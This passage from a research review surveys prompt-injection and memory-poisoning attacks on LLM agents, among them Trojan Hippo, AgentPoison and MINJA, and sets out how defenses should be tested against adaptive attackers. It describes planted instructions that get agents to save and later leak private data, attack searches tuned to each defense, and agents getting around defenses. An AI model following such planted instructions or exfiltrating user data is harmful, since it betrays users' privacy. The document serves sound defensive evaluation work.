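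*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) explains why the standard gradient attack had done so badly against SecAlign. The attack did about as well when it tried random word substitutions as when it used the gradient to choose them, so the gradient was giving it almost no guidance. The checklist for image defenses treats this result as a warning sign that the search isn't working. The paper's own attack first steers the model's attention toward the injected instruction, which gives the usual search a better starting point.

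Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same criticism of Spotlighting and similar defenses, which their designers had tested on a fixed set of handwritten injections. It also warns that a model trained on known attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario.

### How results change with the attacker's budget

Text has no natural equivalent of the limit ε on changes to a picture. SecAlign's designers let the attacker add 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the injected instruction. Pandya and colleagues point out that someone who controls an email or a web page can add far more. They raised the limit in small steps, using 40 test cases and the Llama 3 version of SecAlign:

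| Added tokens | Standard gradient attack | Attack by Pandya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% |

SecAlign still looks fairly strong when the attacker has a budget of 20 tokens, but not at 35. The jump in ASR at 25 tokens may not be due to length alone, because from that length on the attacker could also put tokens before the instruction. Pandya and colleagues therefore want designers to report results across a range of budgets. They consider a defense strong if its ASR rises only slightly when the budget rises a lot.

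The number of attempts matters too. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios, including one where the attacker tried to get an assistant to approve a forged expense claim. Each battle lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

| Defending model | ASR counting only the first round | ASR within 15 rounds |
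|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A benchmark that stopped after the first round would have missed nearly all of these successes. The rates were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save computation.

Attackers with 15 attempts are bound to succeed more often than attackers with one, so Jain and colleagues tested whether learning from earlier attempts also mattered. On three scenarios, they gave some attackers 15 attempts but no record of the earlier ones. Those attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36.

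The group also replayed the messages from 62 successful battles to test how well old attacks carry over. The replays worked 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% against the other models, so attacks collected on one model are a weak test of another.

The results also depended on the attacker's skill. Claude Opus 4.6 won between 14% and 21% of its battles as the attacker, depending on the defender, while GPT-5.4 won between 3% and 7%. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the ASR from 57% to 31%, so the main results may overstate the risk for an agent that keeps a history. The agents also had no tools, and most combinations of scenario and models had only five battles.

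*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much longer campaign, in which an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine defense setups, with more than 20,000 attacks overall. The attacker eventually got past every setup in which the model had to guard its own secrets. Only a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user received it, withstood the campaign, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

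### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

One objection to these tests is that real attackers have limited resources. Pandya and colleagues call their own assumption that the attacker knows the full prompt "often unrealistic". When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger emailing Maria's assistant would not see. A defense that makes attacks slower or more expensive may deter many real attackers, even if a determined one can still get through.

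Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that a defense can provide real security if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, as in cryptography. A defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day doesn't meet that standard.

The objection is right that an ASR under these conditions doesn't estimate Maria's risk. Many attackers will send one crude injection to thousands of people and never adapt it. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks and are worth having as one layer among several. Security researcher Bruce Schneier and his coauthors go further. The Berkman Klein Center's *promptware kill chain* (2026) summarizes their proposal that defenders assume the injection gets in and try to block the later steps, including persistence,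 the step that involves memory.

But anyone who defends a product by arguing that it makes attackers work harder should show that it does. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first working attack with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, excluding cases where it never found one. Spotlighting therefore added almost nothing to the attacker's work. PIGuard more than tripled it, but 46 automated queries still take little effort.

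An attacker may also need to do that work only once. Once they find an email that works against their own copy of Maria's assistant, they can send it to everyone who uses the same product. The 67% success rate for replays against the same model suggests that many such emails would keep working. Adapting an attack also takes less skill than it used to. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that AI coding assistants could read a defense's code, work out its hidden assumptions and write new attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60% across three recent defenses.

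Nasr and colleagues are therefore right to reject a claim of near-zero risk when a few dozen queries disprove it. Their main results are less informative about a defense that would hold for 800 queries and fail at 8,000. Such a defense could still be useful to Maria if the assistant's provider limits how often anyone can try. The budget curves that Pandya and colleagues ask for would distinguish between these two kinds of defense, if designers also measure what each attempt requires of a real attacker.

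## What must a threat model for a memory defense state?

A threat model for a memory defense states what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can observe, what resources the attacker has, and what the defender trusts. If researchers leave one of these out, readers can't tell which attackers the result applies to, and another team that makes a different assumption may measure a much higher or lower success rate.

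Trojan Hippo, the attack that Piet and colleagues tested on their simulated email assistant, is a useful example because they state most of these points. Suppose a stranger sends Maria an email with a hidden instruction, and her assistant saves the instruction to memory while reading the inbox. Nothing happens for weeks, until Maria mentions her income while asking about her tax return. The assistant then emails her message to the stranger.

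### The attacker's goal

The Trojan Hippo attacker wants private data sent to an address they control, but attackers may have other goals for an assistant like Maria's. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) lists four: corrupting what the agent tells the user or does, getting it to disclose private information, having it secretly report on the user's activities, and making it act beyond its intended scope. A defense that blocks outgoing mail may stop the disclosure and secret reporting but do little about corrupted answers or actions.

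If the goal is missing, nobody knows what "success" counted. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, define end-to-end success as the product of three yes-or-no outcomes:

success = injected × retrieved × used

The researchers mostly report the three stages of the attack separately. GPT-5.5 saved the planted memory in up to 99.8% of cases. Once an agent had retrieved such a memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the memory in only 15 of the 200 cases aimed at agent actions, so the researchers tested the later stages without requiring the first to succeed. The 60–89% range therefore doesn't measure how often the whole attack would work.

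### The write channel

A threat model must state the channel through which malicious content reaches the agent. In Trojan Hippo, the content arrives in an email that the agent reads through a tool. If the threat model doesn't name a channel, evaluators may test only the one that is easiest to set up, and the defense may not cover the others.

MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases by Dash and colleagues, is a good check on coverage. They sort attacks into six classes and link each to one of their four write channels.

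| What the attacker plants | Write channel | Saved by OpenClaw | Saved by Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | Explicit request | 18% | 43% |
| A command that waits for a common reply from the user | Explicit request | 68% | 76% |
| A claim repeated until it looks important | Summary | 45% | 85% |
| A made-up fact that fits the saving policy | Standing instruction | 8% | 65% |
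| A false record of an earlier success | Standing instruction | 32% | 73% |
| A harmful step in a task | Reusable procedure | No such channel | 58% |

Someone who tested a defense on OpenClaw with made-up facts alone would see few successes even if the defense did nothing.

Dash and colleagues also identify nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of who said what. Two are in the prompts: vague rules about what to save, and summary instructions that ignore where the text came from. The other five are in the architecture:

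- Nothing checks an entry before the agent saves it.
- Text from all sources shares one context.
- Outside text can influence when the agent writes a summary.
- Nothing checks a new procedure.
- An agent that refines its own procedures may build further steps around a harmful one.

A designer can use this list to state which weaknesses the defense addresses and which ones the tests covered. The list is incomplete, since *MemPoison* (2026) also includes messages from other agents as a channel, and cases where each stored record looks harmless and the records cause damage only when the agent retrieves several together. MPBench tested only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web pages, it pasted the attacker's text into the context with a label and an instruction to treat the text as untrusted, so those cases didn't test the tools that would normally fetch the text.

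### Access

Published attacks assume three main levels of access.

An attacker with direct write access can add entries to the memory store. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, plant a few examples that the agent retrieves when a request contains a trigger phrase. The retrieved examples might make a driving agent stop suddenly.

An attacker with query access uses the agent as any other user does. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack of this kind on agents whose users all share one memory. The attacker's queries lead a medical agent to reason as if one patient's data were filed under another patient's ID. The agent saves that reasoning and reuses it when another user asks about the first patient.

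The Trojan Hippo attacker controls only third-party content that the agent reads. They can't change the agent's code, its system prompt or Maria's requests, and they can't read or edit the memory store.

A threat model must state the attacker's level of access, because omitting it can make a test meaningless. An attack that writes directly to the store skips any filter on the write path, so it doesn't test that filter. A single study sometimes needs several access assumptions. *MemForm* (2026) states one for each interface it tests and marks direct control of the stored content as the stronger setting.

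### Knowledge and feedback

Piet and colleagues assume the attacker knows the system prompt, the memory backend and the tools, but has no access to the model's weights. They search for a separate attack against each defense.

A threat model should also state what the attacker knows about the victim. Torres and colleagues distinguish outsiders, who have only public information, from employees, contractors and vendors, who know the names of coworkers and current projects, so they can write more convincing emails.

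In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge of the memory system helps an attacker. They planted one malicious text in a tool result and counted the runs in which the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at least one later session. They then had a language model improve the text using a description of the memory system and the results of trial runs in a separate environment.

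| Memory system | Original text | Text tuned to the memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% |
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% |

Mem0 looks like the safest of the five memory systems against the original text, but Graphiti does better against the tuned version. Anyone choosing a system from the first column would need to know that the attacker there hadn't adapted.

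Feedback is what the attacker learns from each attempt. The Trojan Hippo attacker gets almost none from Maria's assistant. The attacker sees only whether her data arrives. If it doesn't, the assistant may have ignored the email, failed to save the instruction or blocked the outgoing message, and the attacker can't tell which.

An attacker who knows the system can build a copy and watch everything that happens inside it. Piet and colleagues' automated search does essentially this, using detailed feedback from a training version of the assistant. A threat model should therefore state separately what the attacker can observe on the real target and on a copy. Otherwise, a designer might assume the system is protected because the real target reveals little, even though the attacker can do all the tuning on a copy.

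### Budget and attempts

The attacker's budget covers how many items they can plant, how often they can try and how much computation they can use to prepare. Chen and colleagues planted between 2 and 20 entries in their main experiments. Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15 attack queries per target, and submitted each in several progressively shorter versions.

Without these numbers, an attack can look more practical than it is. Torres and colleagues criticize an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, because it requires the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop it.

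The Trojan Hippo threat model is least explicit about how many emails the attacker may send to Maria. Each test case contains one planted item, but Piet and colleagues set no limit on the number of emails. They do cap the number of iterations in their search for a good attack.

### Sessions and delay

Trojan Hippo allows any number of ordinary sessions between the planting and the theft. Evaluators have to choose specific numbers to test, and their choice can reverse the result.

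Yang and colleagues ran sequences of up to 60 sessions. On four of their five memory systems, the planted text affected fewer tasks as time passed. On Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the context, it still affected about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions. The researchers then filled each memory with an average of 48 ordinary conversations before planting anything. Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no later effects, perhaps because the existing memories made the new text unlikely to be kept permanently.

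The number of later sessions also affects how to interpret a low rate. With the same conversations in memory, the planted text affected only 5% of later tasks on Memora, but 45% of runs had at least one affected task, and one may be enough to leak private data.

### What the defender trusts

Piet and colleagues trust the user and the agent's developer, and treat all external data as untrusted. They also assume that nobody has broken into Maria's email account and that an attacker can fake a display name but can't forge a message from Maria herself.

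Every defense depends on some assumptions of this kind, and attackers will look for ways around them. For example, a defense might trust any memory recorded as coming from the user. *Is it my preference?* (2026) found that memory systems recorded other people's messages as the user's own, and traced the error to when the system forms the memory. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are also a problem for such a defense, because they put a company's text in the user's own prompt.

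Piet and colleagues end their threat model with the property a defense must preserve: no sequence of attacker-controlled external content may cause the agent to send the user's information anywhere without the user's consent.

This covers more than their tests, since it allows any number of emails in any order. It doesn't cover false answers, such as the wrong day for a meeting. It also needs a definition of "consent". In an example from Torres and colleagues, an attacker's email gives a false new address for a coworker, and the agent remembers it. When the user next asks the agent to write to that coworker, the message goes to the attacker. The user agreed to send the message, but not to that recipient, so testers have to decide beforehand whether this counts as a leak.

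### Why the published success rates aren't comparable

The last column of the table below describes a much simpler attack. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) filled 1.2% of a memory with plainly worded false statements, using no hidden commands and no tuning.

| | AgentPoison | MINJA | Trojan Hippo | Plain false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A chosen harmful action when a trigger appears | Using one patient's, drug's or product's data in place of another's | Theft of private data | False beliefs |
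| Access | Direct writes, plus a trigger in the user's request | Queries as an ordinary user of a shared memory | Content read through tools | Writes through an untrusted channel |
| Knowledge and feedback | Full access to the embedding model | Replies to the attacker's own queries | Knows the system and defense; sees only stolen data that arrives | Knows the likely questions; gets no feedback |
| Planted material | 2 to 20 entries | 10 or 15 queries, each in several versions | One item per test | Three short exchanges per question |
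| Reported result | 81% retrieval, 63% harmful outcome | 77% success | Up to 85% or 100%, depending on the model | Correct answers fall from 85% to 30% |

The percentages in the last row measure different events. AgentPoison's 81% is the share of test requests for which every retrieved example was malicious. MINJA's 77% is the share of questions about the victim that produced the attacker's reasoning. Trojan Hippo's figure counts completed thefts. Karunanidhi measures how useful the memory remains, because an attack can ruin a memory without making the agent repeat the attacker's answer. Some of the lost accuracy comes from false statements that push the true ones out of the results.

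Even AgentPoison's measures can diverge. One version of the medical agent took the target action in only 21.5% of the cases with successful retrieval, but the harmful outcome occurred in 65.6% of all cases.

A single unstated assumption can also change a result substantially. In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) tested AgentPoison with ordinary user requests, and 25% of them retrieved a poisoned entry. When the requests included the trigger phrase, as Chen and colleagues had specified, 100% did. The second test assumes that the attacker can put a phrase in someone else's request, which takes more than write access to the memory.

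### What happened when researchers re-tested MINJA

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues re-tested MINJA in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) because they suspected its success depended on a nearly empty memory. They used a medical-records agent, one pair of patients, one question about the length of a hospital stay, and 50 wordings of the attack. They first ran the attack on an empty memory, then added six legitimate records, two of them about the patient under attack.

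| Legitimate records in memory | Records retrieved per question | ASR on GPT-4o-mini | ASR on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | about 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six ordinary records were enough to stop nearly all the attacks when the agent retrieved three records at a time. Using four attack prompts instead of two made no real difference. Retrieving more records helped the attacker, because the malicious ones no longer had to be among the closest three. On Llama, the agent still saved almost every malicious record but stopped acting on them.

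MINJA's high success rate therefore seems to have depended on a lack of competing legitimate records. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that almost every attack they tried worked on a medical agent with four stored records, so they added 700 to make the test harder.

The re-test doesn't prove that MINJA fails in practice, though. Sunil and colleagues sent two or four attack prompts, while Dong and colleagues used 15 attack queries for each medical target. They also retrieved records by edit distance, which counts the characters that differ between two texts, instead of comparing meanings with embeddings as Dong and colleagues did. A malicious record that mentions a second patient's ID differs from an ordinary question by more characters, so edit distance makes it less likely to be retrieved. Nobody adapted the attack to the fuller memory, so the 6% is the success rate of an attacker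 who didn't know about the six records or didn't respond to them.

Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of legitimate queries from 25 to 100, all unrelated to the target. On one set of medical records, the ASR fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On another it fell from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on a shopping site it hardly changed. They suspect the attack weakened on the first set because its questions are short and similar across patients. So the effect of a fuller memory depends a lot on the data. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective against a hospital's millions of records, which is plausible but untested.

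### Does the attacker have to be realistic?

Researchers disagree about how much access to grant the attacker. Dong and colleagues argue that real attackers often lack the privileged access that AgentPoison requires. Torres and colleagues call both AgentPoison and MINJA impractical because the attacker needs access to the memory or to the agent itself. The studies by Piet and colleagues and by Dash and colleagues exclude attackers with either kind of access.

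How an attacker can reach an agent's memory depends largely on the deployment. Chen and colleagues point out that an outside company may host the memory, or that the agent may rely on Wikipedia pages, which anyone can edit. Hospital staff may well share one memory, and then any of them could try MINJA. Maria's memory is private, so an attacker would have to take over her account first.

Piet and colleagues justify giving their attacker so much knowledge with the familiar argument that if a defense stops a strong attacker, it should also stop weaker ones.

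This argument is sound for knowledge but needs more care for access. It holds only if the stronger attacker has the same goal as the weaker one and can do everything the weaker one can. AgentPoison's attacker can write to the store but depends on a trigger phrase in the request, while Trojan Hippo's attack activates when Maria brings up a particular subject herself. A defense that reliably removed trigger phrases would stop AgentPoison but not Trojan Hippo, even though AgentPoison assumes more access to the memory.

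The bound also works in only one direction. A defense that fails against direct writes may still stop malicious emails, because an email has to get past every check on the write path. Testing at both levels shows how much those checks contribute. *Membrane* (2026) runs both tests on a defense that stores what it learns about which requests to refuse. The defense retrieved poisoned entries 2.3% to 7.5% of the time when the attacker had to go through the normal learning process, and 3.5% to 9.2% of the time when the attacker wrote to the store directly. Bypassing the write path helped this attacker only a little, but the threat model excludes attackers who also have the defense's prompt and can tailor entries to it.

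## How is a memory defense tested against an attacker who knows it?

Researchers search for a new attack while the defense is switched on, then try that attack on cases not used in the search. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the Trojan Hippo study by the same team, does this for that study's simulated email assistant. As before, the attacker wants the assistant to save an instruction from a stranger's email and later send the user's private data to the stranger.

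### A separate attack for every defense

Das and colleagues chose five subjects that could set off the theft: finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity documents. For each combination of subject, memory backend and defense, they ran a separate search for an attack email. The search follows the same loop of proposing, scoring and selecting that Nasr and colleagues used. The test software tries each version of the email on a fresh copy of the assistant, and a second model comments on what went wrong.

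Each defense needs its own search because each creates a different problem for the attacker. An email written for an undefended assistant may be far too long to survive a defense that shortens memories. If the researchers had reused that email, the defense would have looked strong only because nobody had tried a shorter one.

Each search uses one training case, which consists of an invented user, a history of conversations and a message containing something private. Das and colleagues then try the best email on four held-out cases about the same subject, with different names, figures and wording. Without these, the search could produce an email that works only because it matches one user's way of asking about a loan, and a real attacker can't know how a user will word a question. The same software generates the training and held-out cases, so they are still fairly similar, and the test doesn't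 show how well the email would work on a very different user.

An attack counts as successful if all the personal information in the user's message appears in an email to the attacker. Anyone can check this in the outgoing mail, without relying on a model to judge whether the assistant misbehaved. If the user's message includes an income and an employer, an email that leaks only the income counts as a failed attack, so the attack success rate (ASR) may understate the harm.

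### Results with and without simple defenses

The assistant goes through up to 100 harmless sessions between reading the email and hearing the private information. Das and colleagues ran the full search against two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. They tested the information-flow policy and three simpler defenses:

- The assistant stores only what the user writes, and none of its own replies or tool results.
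- The assistant stores nothing more in a session once it has read the inbox.
- Each memory can be at most 80 characters long.

These are the success rates after 100 harmless sessions, based on 20 held-out cases each:

| Defense | Model | Explicit list | Extracted facts (Mem0) | Retrieval over past conversations | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
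| None | GPT-5-mini | 15% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| User messages only | Gemini 3.1 Pro | n/a | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| User messages only | GPT-5-mini | n/a | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No writes after reading the inbox | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| No writes after reading the inbox | GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Short memories | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 20% | 30% | n/a |
| Short memories | GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 15% | n/a |

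Two combinations of memory type and defense make no sense. A defense that separates the user's words from everything else doesn't suit an explicit list, because the assistant writes the notes itself and Das and colleagues found no reliable way to make it keep the two apart. Shortening each memory is impossible with a sliding window, which doesn't store individual memories.

The first two defenses stopped nearly every attack. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may not have depended on memory. An assistant on Gemini with no memory also leaked data in 5% of cases, presumably because it read the inbox again while answering. Without this control, a reader might attribute the last 5% to a weakness in the memory defense.

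Short memories did much worse on Gemini, which shows why the search has to run against the defense. Das and colleagues picked 80 characters because it was less than a fifth of the average length of some successful attack emails they had looked at, but those emails were written without a length limit. When the search had to work within the limit, it found instructions that fit, and on the explicit list the defense didn't lower the ASR at all.

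The results by subject suggest that the search sometimes missed attacks. On Gemini with an explicit list, the finance emails succeeded in 50% of cases with no defense and in 100% with short memories. With Mem0, the identity emails never worked on the undefended assistant but worked in half the cases when memories were short. An attacker should do at least as well against no defense as against some defense, and the opposite result was one of the warning signs for image defenses. With only four cases per subject, luck may explain part of the difference. More likely, the search against the undefended assistant stopped before it found the best email. Some of the zeros in the table could have the same cause.

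Averages also hide how uneven the risk is. GPT-5-mini's 15% on the explicit list came entirely from tax, where three of the four attacks worked.

### How an average can hide a broken task

Das and colleagues measured utility on seven kinds of task, without any attack. The results for Gemini with retrieval over past conversations show which kinds of task each defense impairs.

| Task | No defense | User messages only | No writes after reading the inbox | Short memories |
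|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% |
| Recall something from long ago | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reply to an email without using memory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reply using an earlier conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Recall something from a session that read the inbox | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
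| Reply using something from such a session | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 99% | 89% | 71% | 89% |
| **Harmonic mean** | 99% | 70% | 0% | 88% |

The arithmetic mean adds up the seven scores and divides by seven. The harmonic mean divides seven by the sum of their reciprocals:

HM = 7 / (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

A very low score has a very large reciprocal, so it sharply lowers the harmonic mean, and a single zero makes the harmonic mean zero. Blocking memory writes after the assistant reads the inbox leaves it able to do five tasks as well as before but unable to do the other two. The arithmetic mean is 71%, which could suggest that the assistant is somewhat worse at everything. If Maria mentions an event's budget after reading her mail with the assistant, it won't know the budget next week.

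The harmonic mean also distinguishes two defenses with the same arithmetic mean, 89%. Keeping memories short makes the assistant slightly worse at several tasks. Storing only the user's messages leaves almost all tasks unaffected, but the assistant usually can't recall what it suggested last time.

The harmonic mean is better for flagging failure on a single task than for measuring quality, though. With a sliding window and no defense, Gemini has a harmonic mean of 0% because it never recalls old information, while GPT-5-mini has one of 27%, largely because it scores 5% on that recall task. A defense tested on Gemini's sliding window can't lower the harmonic mean, which is already zero. The scores for individual tasks are more useful than either mean.

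Das and colleagues suggest weighting the tasks by how people use the assistant, and give weights for three kinds of user. With their weights for someone who mostly asks the assistant to recall things, blocking writes preserves about 91% of utility in the table above, and storing only user messages preserves 87%. For someone who mostly handles email, blocking writes preserves 72% and storing only user messages preserves 90%, so which defense preserves more utility depends on the user. The weights are guesses, because there is no public data on how people divide their time with such assistants.

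### The order of sessions, and an attack borrowed from another model

The undefended ASR varied with the number of harmless sessions but showed no clear trend. To find out why, Das and colleagues shuffled the same 100 conversations 20 times. The standard deviation of the ASR was 43 percentage points with retrieval and 33 with the sliding window. In 14 of the 20 sliding-window trials, every attack succeeded, and in the other six, far fewer did.

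The order of conversations can affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the attacker changes nothing. A defense tested on a single order could therefore look effective when most of the attack's failure was due to an order that happened to be bad for the attacker. Testers can reduce this problem by using the same set of several orders with and without the defense. Testing more cases in a single order doesn't help, and neither does a confidence interval calculated from those cases.

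Das and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the same emails they had optimized for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. They didn't run the search against GPT-5 itself because of the cost.

| Memory backend | GPT-5-mini, attack optimized for it | GPT-5, same attack |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 85% | 0% |
| Retrieval over past conversations | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding window | 60% | 35% |

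The 70% result is good evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable with that backend, but these emails are a static attack set for GPT-5, so the 0% result is poor evidence that it is safe with Mem0. Das and colleagues expect a full search to do considerably better.

### Storing, retrieving and acting

If the attacker never receives the stolen email, researchers need to find out whether the assistant failed to save the attacker's instruction, failed to retrieve it or ignored it. These cases need different defenses, and a change to the model or the memory backend may remove one protection while leaving the others.

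The study of "sleeper" memories by Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three stages separately. These are the results for memories meant to make an agent take some action, when the user's later request is on a related subject:

| Stage | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stores the planted memory | 97% | 6.5% |
| Memory system retrieves it for a related request | 98% | 94% |
| Agent acts on it once retrieved | 83% | 60% |

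Claude Sonnet 4.6 was hard to attack almost entirely because it rarely stored the planted memory. A separate memory manager saved it at a similar rate, 5.5%. Once a planted memory was stored, the later stages offered much less protection, which a single end-to-end number would not have shown.

Test results also depend heavily on whether the later request is related to these memories. Across the six models tested, the memory system retrieved them for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. A test with mostly unrelated requests would make almost any memory system look safe.

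Measuring the stages separately also has a drawback, because multiplying their rates doesn't reliably give the end-to-end rate. Pulipaka and colleagues report both the stage rates and end-to-end rates. For GPT-5.4, the product of the stage rates is about 79%, but the highest end-to-end rate they report for any model on related action requests is 66%. The comparison is rough, but one possible reason for the gap is that the memories an agent stores most readily aren't the ones it acts on most readily, whereas multiplying the rates is valid only if the two are unrelated. Researchers therefore need to measure the end-to-end rate as well.

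One study tested several defenses, only at the storage stage, against an attack built for undefended models and an adaptive attack designed using the defended prompt. In one defense, an automated process repeatedly rewrote the system prompt so that the model would reject planted memories. Against Kimi-K2.6 with this defense, the original attack succeeded 6.2% of the time for memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and the adaptive attack 64.6%. Neither attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. With simpler handwritten instructions on GPT-5.4, the adaptive attack succeeded 56% of the time on action memories, compared with 83.5% for the original. Because the adaptive attack can be the weaker one, a fair test counts whichever attack does better, as with image defenses.

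### When zero means that nothing was tested

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) shows how easily a tester can misread a result of zero. The attacker places a document in a collection that the agent searches. The document looks like a company rule and tells the agent to copy outgoing mail to an outside address. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, which makes the planted rule easy to store. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks in the fourth for a draft of a status email.

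Leong ran this test on 29 versions of commercial models and recorded whether the agent called the save tool, whether the saved text included the attacker's address, and whether the agent sent mail to that address.

| Model | Called the save tool | Saved the address | Sent mail to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
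| GPT-5.6-luna | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The zeros in the last column have different causes. GPT-5.6-luna used the save tool every time but never saved the attacker's address, so counting calls to the tool would have exaggerated the danger. Claude Opus 4.8 saved the address only as part of security warnings. GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's rule in every run but apparently never followed it.

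However, the user had asked only for a draft and hadn't supplied any news to put in it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent no email in those 80 runs. Leong then wrote a new request that included three project updates and asked the agent to send the email to the team. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs and Haiku in 6 of 20. A third model, GPT-5.6-sol, copied in the attacker in 5 of 20 runs, after never doing so in 40 runs of the first test. The three models had sent email in only one of their 120 runs in the first test, so it provided almost no evidence about which recipients they would choose.

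What the agent saved also seems to matter. Haiku and GPT-5.6-sol sent mail to the attacker in 11 of the 17 follow-up runs where they had saved a plain instruction to forward mail, and in none of the 23 where they had saved a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or nothing containing the address. This is only a correlation. The new request also changed both the content and the permission to send, so Leong can't say which change made the difference.

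Two other results of zero leaks came from faults in the test. In an early screening, 21 models produced no leaks in 210 runs because the malicious document wasn't in the collection they searched. In a later round, a software error saved only the label of each memory and lost the text. GPT-5.1 leaked in none of 10 runs with that error and in all 10 without it. Reading back the stored memories would catch the second fault, and running a model known to be vulnerable alongside the others would catch both.

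Leong used the same attack to compare six defenses on nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All nine stored the instruction in every attack run. Seven of them gave stable results without a defense, and on those seven only one defense worked:

| Defense | ASR on the seven models | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters on the user's request | 100% | The filters never saw the document |
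| Two filters on retrieved documents | 100% | The filters saw it and let it through every time |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 100% | The models followed the stored instruction anyway |
| Removing the tool that reads memories back | 0% | The instruction stayed in the store |

The logs show what would need fixing. A better detector might help a filter that sees the document, but it can't help one placed where it never sees it. Three large commercial models each flagged the same document all 50 times they were shown it, although nobody tried to rewrite the document to get past them.

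The last defense also depended on the model. In another group of models, three got around it by searching the document collection again and finding the original instruction there. They sent mail to the attacker in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. The attacker hadn't adapted to the defense, so we can learn little from these rates about what an attacker who knew it could do. A test of a memory defense needs to include every way the same text can get back to the agent.

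### Attacking each part of a defense

Some defenses are built from language models, and an attacker who knows this can try to deceive those models directly. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense called ShadowMem against such attacks. ShadowMem keeps security-relevant facts in a second memory, separate from the agent's own. A memory manager updates this second memory at every step, and a judge reads it before approving or rejecting the agent's next action. The manager and the judge are the same small language model with different prompts.

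ShadowMem's main test involves a malicious user who asks for a chain of harmless-looking steps that together do damage, such as finding a confidential document and then emailing it to a competitor. Wang and colleagues leave poisoning of the agent's own memory out of ShadowMem's scope. But ShadowMem has its own memory, which an attacker can try to poison, so it needs the same kind of test as a defense against memory poisoning.

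Wang and colleagues wrote adaptive attacks against the memory manager, the judge and both together. They compared the full system with an untrained version and with a trained judge that had no shadow memory.

| Version | Original attack | Aimed at the memory manager | Aimed at the judge | Aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager and judge, untrained | 0% | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Judge alone, trained | 16.7% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 25% |
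| Manager and judge, trained | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

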